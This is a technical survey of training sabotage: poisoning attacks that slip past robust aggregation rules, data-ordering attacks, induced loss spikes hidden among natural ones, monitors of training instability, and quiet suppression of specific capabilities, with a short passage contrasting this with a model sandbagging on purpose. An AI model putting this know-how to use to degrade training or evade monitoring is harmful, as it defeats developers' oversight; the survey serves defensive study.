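Suppose four honest workers report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter, which average 0.95, and a fifth worker reports −50. The plain average of all five is −9.24. The median is 0.9, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops the highest and lowest values, so both rules remove almost all of the damage. If the fifth worker reports 0.8 instead, no value looks out of place. The median and the trimmed mean are still 0.9, but the plain average is 0.92, which is closer to the honest average.

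*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. Earlier attackers had sent extreme values, which the rules were built to reject. In this attack, the corrupted workers all make the same small change, within the normal spread of honest updates. They don't need to see the honest workers' data, because they can estimate that spread from their own.

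The team first measured how a bias shared by every worker affects accuracy. With no corruption, its CIFAR-10 model reached 59.6% accuracy. When all 51 workers shifted every parameter by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell to 28.4%, and at one standard deviation it fell to 20.9%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same two shifts lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%, respectively. MNIST is an easier task on which honest workers agree more closely, so the same number of standard deviations was a smaller absolute shift.

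Then the team corrupted about a fifth of the workers. On CIFAR-10, with a shift of one standard deviation, the model lost 28% of its accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under a version of the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum. (These must be relative losses, since the model's accuracy was only 59.6% to begin with.) Under Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, it lost 52%. Krum did worst because, among thousands of parameters, every honest update is far from the middle on at least a few, while the corrupted update is moderately close on all of them. Krum can therefore select the corrupted update and discard all the others. Even with 5% of workers corrupted, the model lost a third of its accuracy under Krum.

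Baruch and colleagues considered sabotage a poor goal because, in their view, the attacker gains nothing afterwards, and the operator notices that the model is failing and starts to block workers. This objection is fair if the attack halves a model's accuracy, but weaker if it lowers accuracy by only one or two points. A rival also does gain from a competitor's weaker model.

### What the guarantees leave open

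Each of these rules came with a mathematical guarantee, and the attacks did not refute the proofs. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, explain why the proofs offer less than they seem to. Krum's requires that fewer than $(m-2)/2$ participants are corrupted, and Bulyan's that no more than $(m-3)/4$ are. The strongest results for the median and the trimmed mean also assume a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss is not. For $n$ training examples per participant, the trimmed mean's error is then of the order

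$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{c}{m\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constant factors, so errors of $1/\sqrt n$ and $100/\sqrt n$ count as the same, and a model can satisfy the guarantee even if its error is too large for it to be useful.

In each round, an attack devised by Fang's team pushed the shared model as far as it could in the direction opposite to honest training. Under the Krum aggregation rule, this raised the error rate of an MNIST classifier from 11% to 75%. Tampering only with the corrupted participants' training data did much less damage. The team also tested a defence that discards any update that raises the loss on a separate validation set. It stopped attacks designed for the trimmed mean, but not those designed for Krum.

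Large models add a problem of scale. Rules that handle each parameter separately can let through a small error on every one, and the errors combine. If a corrupted share $\epsilon$ can shift each of $d$ parameters by about $\sqrt\epsilon$ standard deviations, the total error has length

$$\sqrt{d\times(\sqrt{\epsilon})^2}=\sqrt{\epsilon d}$$

For a million parameters, the factor $\sqrt d$ is 1,000. Stronger rules avoid it by comparing whole updates. They find the direction in which the updates differ most and remove those that lie too far along it, which keeps the error near $\sqrt\epsilon$ for any number of parameters.

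Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, found that these stronger rules lose their advantage in practice. Finding the exact direction of greatest variation takes about $d^3$ operations, or $10^{27}$ per step for a billion parameters, so practical versions cut the updates into small chunks and check each one separately. Their attack adds nearly the maximum error allowed to every chunk, which brings back the factor of $\sqrt d$. With 20% of the updates corrupted, accuracy fell in several cases from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by less than five points in the same tests.

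Choudhary and colleagues consider the amount of computation a fundamental obstacle, but they also mention approximate methods that need about $n^2d$ operations for $n$ updates to a model with $d$ parameters. For 100 workers and a billion parameters, that comes to $10^{13}$ operations, which is trivial for a data centre. The obstacle may therefore be less serious for a developer with a few hundred workers than for a service that combines updates from many thousands of phones.

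### Following each worker over time

All the rules so far judge each step in isolation, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this is a weakness in itself. With enough workers, there are always problems on which a rule without memory leaves an error of at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the corrupted fraction and $\mu$ the minimum curvature of the loss. The expression resembles $b^2/(2h)$, the cost of a bias in the one-parameter model. It contains neither the learning rate nor the number of steps, so neither patience nor a more careful schedule will remove the error.

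The remedy is to make each worker send a running average of its gradients, known as worker momentum:

$$m_{t,i}=(1-\beta)\,g_{t,i}+\beta\,m_{t-1,i}$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is worker $i$'s gradient at step $t$ and $\beta$ determines how much of the past it keeps. Honest noise changes direction from step to step and mostly cancels. At $\beta=0.9$ its variance falls to about a nineteenth, and its standard deviation to less than a quarter. A constant shift does not shrink at all. A worker that was one standard deviation away from the others, and so unremarkable, is now more than four away.

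Karimireddy's team combined momentum with a rule called centred clipping, which starts from the previous step's result $v$ and limits how far any worker can pull it:

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the longest pull allowed. On CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them corrupted, this combination came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, even against Baruch's method.

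With memory, the harm also changes in kind. The remaining error now has a bound of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}$$

which falls as the number of steps $T$ grows. Corrupted workers can then delay the run but no longer impose a permanent loss of quality. The delay may be long. With 100 workers, ten of them corrupted, the run needs $1+\delta n=11$ times as many steps to reach the same bound as an honest run, though this is a worst case and ignores constants.

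The proof for centred clipping holds only if at most 10% of workers are corrupted and the same workers remain corrupted throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee convergence if the set of corrupted workers changes at every step. A defective chip meets the second condition as long as it keeps its place in the job, but a run that draws on a changing pool of machines might not meet it.

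### Attacks and defences since 2025

In *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the server keeps one clean example of each category. It feeds these examples to every model it receives, measures how well each model separates the categories, and discards the worst 30%. The main experiments had 500 participants, a tenth of whom took part in each round. When 15% of participants were corrupted and used Baruch's attack on CIFAR-10, the final model reached 72.6% accuracy with FedGraM and 48.8% with the trimmed mean. With 5% corrupted, the figures were 73.9% and 65.6%.

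The other study removed one of the practical difficulties of attacking. Most earlier methods require corrupted participants to exchange information in every round, which someone might detect. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed an attack in which each participant works alone, using only its own data and the shared models that the server sends to everyone. They tested it on six datasets, usually with 20% of participants corrupted. On CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, the stronger version of the attack had these effects:

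| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 10.0% |
| Median | 82.4% | 56.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 29.2% |
| Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum | 81.6% | 59.6% |
| FLTrust, which checks updates against one computed from trusted data | 80.2% | 71.4% |

Guessing would score ten per cent. Mouri's team also ran Baruch's attack in this setting. The plain average lost 39 points and the median only 19, the reverse of what Baruch's own experiments would suggest. Which rule resists attack best evidently depends on the model and the set-up, so a developer cannot choose one from a published comparison alone.

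The two defences that did best, FedGraM and FLTrust, both use trusted data held by the server. Mouri and colleagues object that this contradicts the point of federated learning, in which the server should not hold participants' data. The objection does not apply to a laboratory that trains on its own corpus, because the laboratory can set aside clean text and use it to test what each site sends back.

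### Are such attacks realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that laboratory studies greatly overstate the danger. These studies assume that up to 25% of participants are corrupted. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

The team repeated the attacks, and devised stronger ones, with shares of compromised participants it considered plausible. When 0.1% of participants could alter only their training data, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained with plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. When 0.01% could send any update they liked, it fell to 82.9%. With robust aggregation rules, corrupting 1% of participants usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. Capping the size of each update worked as well as far more elaborate methods.

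How reassuring these results are depends on what counts as harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust because models still converge to high accuracy, but a saboteur who wanted only a slightly worse model would still succeed. The fall to 82.9% is a loss of 3.7 points, more than any in Rahaman's noise experiment. On two other datasets, the same 0.01% lowered accuracy by nine or ten points.

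They also considered training by a small group of organisations, which is closer to a laboratory with several data centres. In this setting, poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging. They did not rule out false updates on technical grounds, but thought them unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their systems. This argument is about how often someone gets in, and does not cover a disloyal employee or a server that an intruder already controls.

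### Changing only the order of the data

A saboteur may be able to damage a model by reordering its training data, without tampering with the gradients. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, damaged models by changing the order of their training examples. Many components handle data on its way to the model, including disks, storage managers and the software that loads batches, and any of them could reorder it. An audit of the dataset would not detect the attack, because the examples themselves are unchanged.

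Order matters because each step changes the point from which the next one starts. If a model trains on batch 1 and then batch 2, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the result is approximately

$$\theta-\eta\,(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2\,g_1$$

where $H_2$ describes the curvature of the loss on batch 2. If the batches change places, the last term becomes $\eta^2H_1g_2$. The difference is tiny for one pair, but a pass through $N$ batches contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. In a random order their effects follow no consistent pattern, whereas a chosen order can make them reinforce one another.

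Shumailov's attacker could not see the model, so it trained a small stand-in on the same data and used the stand-in's errors to decide how to order that data. When the attacker rearranged whole batches, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. But training accuracy rose from 95.5% to over 99%, so anyone watching only the training figures would have thought the run was going unusually well.

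Moving individual examples between batches did far more damage, with accuracy falling to between 26% and 31%. Those figures come from the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting it. Afterwards, the models did little better than guessing.

On AGNews, a dataset of news stories classified by topic, rearranging whole batches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Moving examples between batches reduced accuracy from 90.9% to between 57% and 89%, depending on the method.

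The published attack would not transfer directly to pretraining a large language model. The attacker uses one pass through the data to learn about it, then manipulates training over many more passes, 50 to 200 in these experiments. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Someone who already had the corpus would not need the first pass, but could not count on hiding the attack in the same way. When nearly every batch is new to the model, the training loss measures performance on unseen text, so it would show if the model had stopped learning anything general.

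### How far the results carry to language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers trained with 10% to 25% of the workers corrupted. One bad machine in a large data centre is a much smaller share. For example, a run on 10,000 GPUs that spreads each copy of the model over 64 GPUs has about 156 copies, so a single faulty chip can corrupt one gradient in 156, or about 0.6%.

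When training is spread over a few distant sites, an attacker who controls one site can control a large share of the participants. In the Decoupled DiLoCo trial across four regions of the United States, that share would have been a quarter, which Shejwalkar's team called unrealistic for phones. Four participants are also too few for some of the rules. To tolerate one corrupted participant, Krum's guarantee requires at least five in total and Bulyan's at least seven.

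Robust rules can also lower a model's quality when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested 1,000 participants whose data differed and measured 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the plain average and the trimmed mean, 84.2% for the median and 46.9% for Krum. Karimireddy and colleagues gave 16 honest workers a version of MNIST in which two digits made up three quarters of the examples. With the median or Krum, the model learned only those two digits. The trimmed mean and centred clipping avoided this.

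Karimireddy's team warns that language tasks often have this kind of imbalance. A rule that treats unusual gradients as suspect could stop a language model from learning much of what it otherwise would from rare words or minor languages. A developer that adopted the median to guard against sabotage might therefore cause the harm it was trying to prevent.

Many language models also train in a pipeline, which makes it harder to compare machines' results even when several pipelines run side by side. Lu and colleagues point out that the intermediate results passed forwards depend more on the text in each batch than gradients do. This makes averaging them or looking for outliers less reliable. The machines also exchange results many times in each step, and checking every exchange would slow training considerably.

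In one of the few experiments on language models, Lu's team fine-tuned OPT-350M and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on three collections of text while corrupting what one stage of the pipeline sent to the next. With corruption in 70% of steps, perplexity rose at least sevenfold in eleven of the twelve tests, an increase that would be impossible to miss. On web text, OPT-350M's perplexity went from 41 to more than 3,500.

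Corrupting 30% of steps had inconsistent effects. GPT-2's perplexity on web text rose from 53 to 989 under one form of tampering and to 105 under the other, but in seven of the twelve tests the corrupted model finished with lower perplexity than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, since they had switched off dropout, a standard protection against it. If the clean models had memorised their training text, some interference may have helped. The experiment therefore cannot show how much a mild, steady bias would harm a language model trained from scratch.

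## Loss spikes and divergence, natural and induced

A steady bias can slow a run for weeks before anyone notices, but a loss spike shows up on the engineers' charts almost immediately. Finding its cause is much harder, because healthy runs on healthy machines also spike, and some of them diverge. An investigator who suspects sabotage first has to know how spikes and divergence arise on their own.

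The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how a run can become unstable without any error. If there is no noise or bias, each step multiplies the parameter by $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ the curvature of the loss. When $\eta h$ exceeds 2, the parameter overshoots its best value by more than its original distance from it, and the loss grows at every step. In a real model the curvature varies from place to place, so the growth can stop by itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the loss

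$$L=\tfrac12\,(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

When training starts at a steep point on the loss surface with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of $2/0.95\approx 2.11$. It is not yet known whether spikes in large runs arise this way, but researchers have found several conditions that trigger them.

### Growing attention scores

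The model multiplies queries by keys to get scores, then turns the scores into attention weights. Doubling both the queries and the keys therefore quadruples the scores. If the scores become very large, almost all the weight goes to a single word, and training can diverge.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate. Normalizing the queries and keys, which means rescaling them to a standard size before multiplying them, prevented it. With that change, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.3, roughly a thousand times what large runs normally use.

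In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on models for tabular data, the learned factors that multiply the attention scores grew before the gradient and the loss jumped. Normalization, the usual remedy, kept the loss almost flat, but similar factors in one layer continued to grow, so the engineers removed the factors altogether.

### Optimizer statistics that lag behind the gradients

AdamW divides each step by $\sqrt{v_t}$, where $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients:

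$$v_t=\beta_2\,v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The setting $\beta_2$ determines how slowly the average $v_t$ responds to new gradients. If gradients stay small for a while, $v_t$ shrinks and the steps lengthen. When the gradients grow again, $v_t$ is still too small, and the optimizer takes steps that are too long for some time.

The evidence for this cause is fairly direct. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a small language model that spiked seven times with $\beta_2=0.999$. Before each spike, $v_t$ in parts of the model was multiplied by 0.999003 at each step, so new gradients added almost nothing to the average. At that rate, the updates double in size about every 1,400 steps. Lowering $\beta_2$ so that the average responds faster reduced the spikes. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) reports the same remedy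 for models that match images with text, where the outdated average was mainly a problem in the first layer.

Engineers can also set off such a spike by changing the schedule. In *COPUS* (2026), a study of training with a changing batch size, the loss spiked at several of the changes because the learning rate rose immediately while $v_t$ still reflected the old gradients. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) examined runs at Meta with up to 546 billion parameters and found that Adam could enter a state in which its updates were large but almost unrelated to the direction that reduces the loss.

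### Unusual batches

Some spikes come from the data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early ones to passages of little more than a single repeated token. The team then excluded any sample with fewer than 82 different tokens among its 8,192. Hugging Face had a similar case while training SmolLM3, when one long code file filled a whole batch.

More often, the batch triggers a spike but is not its only cause. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models, describes two pairs of models that saw identical batches in the same order. In one pair, the 7-billion-parameter model spiked 509 times and the 32-billion-parameter model 105 times. In the other, the counts were 226 and 33. These totals include spikes on stretches of training that the team later discarded. If the batches alone were responsible, the models in each pair should have spiked about equally often.

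Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, reached the same conclusion by intervening in training. When they skipped the batch that had set off a spike and restored the optimizer's earlier state, another spike soon followed. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

### Low-precision arithmetic

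Chen's team also studied a slower kind of failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then diverges for good. It begins in the last layer, which gives every possible next token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Under Adam, all the scores tend to drift upwards together. In exact arithmetic this would not matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But computers round, and in bfloat16 neighbouring numbers are less than 0.01 apart just above 1 and 0.5 apart around 100. Two tokens with scores of 1.0 and 1.2 have clearly different probabilities, but if both scores drift up by 100, both round to 101 and the probabilities become equal.

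To test this explanation, the team trained 28-million-parameter models for far longer than usual and varied only the precision of the last layer. The lowest-precision models diverged first, and models with the standard mixture of formats diverged later. The 32-bit models stayed stable with all five random seeds. Rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The researchers used unusually high learning rates to provoke the problem and caution that spikes in large production runs may behave differently.

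A production team encountered a related problem during early experiments for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). The loss sometimes jumped and never recovered, but the jump often did not recur when engineers resumed from a nearby checkpoint. Simulations suggested that the cause was rounding errors in Muon, an optimizer that many developers now use in place of AdamW. The spikes stopped after the team switched one calculation to a number format with more digits.

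### What gradient clipping does

Gradient clipping is the standard protection against a single huge gradient. A worked example with Adam shows what it prevents. Suppose that a parameter's ordinary gradients all equal 1, so that $v$ is also 1, and that one gradient is 1,000 times larger. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the average jumps to

$$v=0.95\times1+0.05\times1{,}000^2\approx50{,}001$$

and $k$ steps later it is still

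$$v_k\approx1+50{,}000\times0.95^k$$

Since Adam divides by $\sqrt v$, ordinary gradients now move the parameter much less than they should:

| Steps after the large gradient | $v$ | Step length for an ordinary gradient, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,001 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 3,848 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 297 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 24 | 21% |
| 210 | 2.05 | 70% |
| 250 | 1.13 | 94% |

The slowdown therefore lasts about 210 steps, and the parameter loses about 185 steps' worth of progress. The bad gradient itself moves the parameter by only about six ordinary steps in its own direction, because it also inflates the denominator. This assumes the usual setting of 0.9 for Adam's other running average.

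If clipping first cuts the gradient to ordinary size, $v$ does not change and the bad gradient counts for one ordinary step. If it points the wrong way, the parameter loses two steps of progress instead of about 190. But clipping does not correct the gradient's direction, and it leaves a wrong gradient of ordinary size unchanged, so it does not protect against the small, consistent bias that corrupted workers can introduce.

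Without clipping, the damage can be worse than in the example. In one of Altenbernd and colleagues' fault-injection runs, a corrupted gradient was so large that $v$ became infinite. Multiplying $v$ by 0.95 at each step left it infinite, so the optimizer stopped updating the affected parameters.

A clipped gradient is weak evidence of tampering, because clipping is routine. During training of the largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, clipping took effect in 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

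### Limits on attention scores

Besides normalization, developers use a method called QK-Clip, which the Chinese lab Moonshot introduced with its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. After each step, the software finds the largest attention score, $s_{\max}$, and compares it with a limit $s^*$. In the version that Kimi published on its website, it then shrinks the queries and keys so that every score is multiplied by

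$$\gamma=\min\!\left(1,\frac{s^*}{s_{\max}}\right)$$

If the limit is 100 and the largest score 400, halving both the queries and the keys brings the score down to 100.

A badly designed cap of this kind can do harm. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model in which several sets of queries share one set of keys. In preliminary experiments, repeated clipping shrank the shared keys faster than training could restore them, and they decayed towards zero. Normalization may work better where it is practical. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) found that normalization kept the scores lower than QK-Clip did and left fewer large jumps in the gradient.

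### Returning to a checkpoint and skipping data

After a loss spike, engineers usually go back to a checkpoint. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, spiked roughly 20 times during training. *COPUS* recounts that the engineers restarted about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that triggered it. They also replayed the suspect batches from other checkpoints, and Chen and colleagues note that the spikes did not recur. This supports the view that a spike needs both a particular batch and a model in a vulnerable state.

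Other teams skip less data. For the Ling models described in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the software discards an update affected by a spike and returns its data to the pool for a later batch. The Ling team distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass in a few steps and barely affect the model, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to random guessing.

Rollback can fail repeatedly. Near step 199,555 of the K2 flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Engineers resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. The run passed that point only after a rollback to step 196,000. Trouble recurred later in the run, and at one stretch it restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback got it through.

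DeepSeek had a similar experience with its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rollbacks helped only temporarily. The spikes consistently accompanied extreme values in the model's experts, which are specialised sub-networks. A small component called the router assigns tokens to them. DeepSeek capped the extreme values. It also built a system that responds to a spike with a short rollback and then temporarily uses a slightly older copy of the parameters for routing. Both measures worked, but DeepSeek does not fully understand why.

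### How often large runs still spike

Recent training runs vary widely in how often the loss spikes. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports no spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports none in three models, the largest of which has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Step 3.5 Flash had one spike. DeepSeek describes notable instability, and the K2 flagship had hundreds of spikes.

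Part of the difference comes from how teams count. The K2 Team used a statistical detector that compares the loss $L_t$ with its recent median $\tilde L_t$:

$$z_t=\frac{L_t-\tilde L_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

MAD is the median distance from $\tilde L_t$, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Any step with $z_t$ above 5 starts a spike. This rule catches many small events, including single-step jumps that did not affect later training. Half of the flagship's spikes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer.

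Even so, the flagship was less stable than the others. Over 450,000 steps, the detector found 154 spikes in the training that produced the final model and another 222 on abandoned branches. The team rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. Four of the five smaller models needed at most 1.2 such rollbacks per 100,000 steps. A developer therefore cannot use another laboratory's spike count, or even that of another model in the same family, to estimate how many spikes to expect.

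### How an induced spike would compare

Natural loss spikes vary so widely that a single induced spike need not look unusual. Any differences are more likely to appear in the circumstances around the spike.

**Timing** is informative only relative to the schedule. The smallest K2 model, whose learning rate fell steadily, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training. The larger models kept a constant learning rate and spiked throughout, so a late spike would be odd in the smallest model's run but ordinary in theirs. A spike that follows a particular employee's login is harder to explain innocently than one just after a batch-size change. Timing is also harder to interpret when the cause long precedes the effect, as in the failures that Chen's team studied, which had been building up for most of the run.

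**Affected layers.** Natural causes of instability tend to affect particular layers, such as the last layer for drifting output scores, and most develop gradually, whereas injected faults can act instantly. Altenbernd's team saw the largest attention score jump to between 3,000 and $3\times10^{20}$, while in healthy training it changed smoothly. They argue that even an unusually large update could not cause such a jump, which makes it strong evidence of corrupted arithmetic, though not of who or what corrupted it. Other faults in the forward pass occasionally caused small loss spikes that looked the same as normal ones.

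**Repetition after a restart** depends on where the problem lies. If someone altered a single update once, the spike should disappear on a rerun. However, many of the rounding failures in Step 3.5 Flash also disappeared on a rerun, and the faulty chip at ByteDance produced intermittent spikes. If the checkpoint itself is damaged, the spike can return at almost the same step, as it did in the K2 flagship, where nothing suggested sabotage.

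Investigators can test whether a spike **depends on the batch** by running the same data from several checkpoints. Data that cause a spike from all of them deserve a close look, though the two spikes in Mellum2 show that the cause may be ordinary bad text. The test would also miss a malicious batch that works only on a vulnerable model.

### Monitors that watch the model's internals

Better monitoring could show what was changing before the loss rose, but the gradient's overall size is of little use for this. In the K2 flagship, it clearly predicted a spike only in the last ten steps beforehand, when each standard deviation of increase nearly doubled the odds of one. The team suspects that this increase was already part of the spike.

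Forecasting from the recorded curves works somewhat further ahead. Zhao and colleagues gave monitors a short window of data that ended before the failure. When the window ended 10% of the run before the failure, the best language model ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 67% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. At 2%, the figure was 73% to 74%, but even that is too unreliable to justify stopping an expensive run.

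Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, designed monitors for particular mechanisms instead. One is meant to detect biased rounding errors in FlashAttention, the standard software for computing attention. Biased errors add up, while random ones mostly cancel, so the accumulated change in the parameters should become concentrated in a few directions. The monitor measures how widely the change in the attention parameters over the previous 500 steps is spread across directions.

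The team tested the monitor on an 8-billion-parameter model by deliberately rounding numbers in the gradient calculation. With the harshest rounding, one measure of spread had fallen to 51% of its value in a clean run by step 15,000, while the same measure applied to the parameters was still at 96%. At that point, loss and gradient were still falling and test accuracy was still rising. The loss began to rise near step 19,000, about 4,000 steps later. With milder rounding, the loss began to rise at step 36,000, and the monitor again changed first.

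A second monitor measures how evenly the router spreads its choices among the experts. The attention fault initially changed this measurement by less than 0.6%, while an attention measure fell by about 13%. Comparing the two could help engineers locate a fault.

These lead times depend on comparing the run with an otherwise identical clean one, which a laboratory training its largest model does not have. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) shows why this is a problem. Its monitor also measures how many directions a model uses, though in the model's internal representations. In tests that included duplicated data and an excessive learning rate, the monitor responded within 60 steps, but this ranged from 10 steps before the loss on held-out text responded to 50 steps after. It also raised a false alarm on a healthy run in all three trials, despite thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations.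 Healthy runs with different random seeds differed from one another by more than each varied on its own.

Monitors that look for a sudden change within one run don't need a twin run. Altenbernd's detector, which tracks jumps in the size of the optimizer's updates, raised no false alarms in clean runs of 10,000 steps at the chosen setting. However, it gives almost no warning because it reacts to the harmful update itself. The Step 3.5 Flash team watches for experts whose outputs grow far beyond the median in their layer. This revealed dangerous growth in a few experts while the training loss stayed normal.

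Tracking the largest attention score in production has become easier. Huang's team rules it out because it would require invasive changes to FlashAttention or a second calculation. But the Motif 3 engineers changed the software and found that they could extract the score from values it already computes, with negligible extra work.

### Do spikes make good cover?

Spikes offer a saboteur some protection because teams treat them as routine. The K2 Team's software automatically restarted the run after a large enough spike. DeepSeek's software does much the same, and neither response requires anyone to find the cause.

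In an unstable run, extra spikes could also go unnoticed among the natural ones. The K2 flagship needed 29 rollbacks in its first phase and 11 in its slightly longer second phase. If someone had caused ten more in the second phase, the total of 21 would still have looked like an improvement, so counting rollbacks alone would not have exposed the sabotage.

Inducing a loss spike is a poor way to make the finished model worse. The spike draws attention to a particular moment in training, and the rollback that follows removes the damaged parameters. In the K2 flagship's first phase, 69% of spikes occurred on branches that never became part of the final model. The saboteur mostly gains delay, and repeated failures bring in an engineer. The K2 Team set no limit on automatic restarts from one checkpoint so that a run stuck at the same step would prompt someone to investigate.

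As training recipes improve, it also becomes harder to pass off an induced spike as a natural one. In a run like Kimi K2's or Trinity Large's, where the expected number of spikes is close to zero, even one would call for an explanation. Developers of such models have less experience with spikes, but also far fewer to investigate. A saboteur would have more reason in such a run to choose harm that leaves the loss curve smooth.

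## Quiet loss of particular capabilities

A saboteur can damage a skill that barely affects the model's overall loss. This selective suppression leaves the model weak in one area, such as organic chemistry or a particular programming language, while its loss curve and most of its test scores stay normal.

A model with a suppressed skill fails for anyone who uses or tests that skill, whereas testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger will probably miss the backdoor. Unlike general degradation, such as the small loss of accuracy that Rahaman's team caused with gradient noise, selective suppression leaves good scores in other areas, which make the model look healthy.

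The quiet loss of a particular capability is easy to confuse with sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. A sandbagging model has the skill but withholds it, whereas a suppressed model never learned the skill properly or has lost it. Both can get the same score. A little extra training in the area may help tell them apart, since a model that already has the skill should improve faster than one that has to learn it. The difference would be less clear if the suppressed model had mastered closely related skills.

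### Why the average loss hides it

The training loss is an average over all the text. If area $k$ supplies a share $p_k$ of the tokens and the model's loss on them is $L_k$, then

$$L=\sum_k p_k L_k$$

Suppose an area supplies 0.1% of the tokens and sabotage raises the loss on them from 1.5 to 2.0. The model's perplexity there rises from 4.5 to 7.4, which is a severe drop in skill. If the loss on everything else is 2.0, the average loss rises by only 0.025%, from 1.9995 to 2.0000. Marin's unusually accurate forecast, which came within 0.2% of the final loss, would have had to be eight times more accurate to reveal the change.

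A developer can measure the loss separately for each area and still miss a problem, because each area's loss is an average over many tokens. Most tokens in a worked mathematics problem are ordinary prose that any competent model predicts well. If only one token in 20 depends on the mathematics, a rise of 1.0 in the loss on those tokens raises the area's average by just 0.05.

If a saboteur removes text from the training data, the training loss may not show the damage, because it is computed only on the text that remains. Developers therefore need test text for each area, stored separately from the training data so that someone who can edit the corpus cannot also edit the test.

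### Attacks on subpopulations

Most of the experimental evidence comes from classifiers. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that makes a classifier fail on one group of similar inputs while it performs normally on the rest. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places such attacks between those that lower accuracy everywhere and those that target a few specific inputs.

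The attacker in Jagielski's study could only add training examples and could not see the model or its existing training data, but had similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. With 126 added examples, a model trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 74% of one group of images, while its accuracy on other images stayed close to that of a model trained without them. In a face-recognition dataset, 29 added examples raised the error in one group by 50%. The team also tested several existing defences, including some that discard training examples with unusually high loss or unusual gradients, and found serious limitations.

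Jagielski and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that some simple models are inherently vulnerable. These models base each output on the training examples nearest to the input, so bad examples in one region do not affect outputs in others. A language model uses many of the same parameters for all its tasks, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that some groups within Adult, a standard benchmark dataset, are much easier to attack than others, even with state-of-the-art attacks. A successful attack on one group is therefore weak evidence that an attack on another would succeed.

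Rahaman and colleagues used their malicious software add-on to attack subpopulations of images. They sorted images into 40 clusters by similarity and tried to make a classifier give every image in one cluster the same wrong label. Across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, they succeeded on 96.2% to 100% of the targeted images, while accuracy on the others fell by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. If the clusters were equal in size, each held 2.5% of the images, so mislabeling a whole cluster would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

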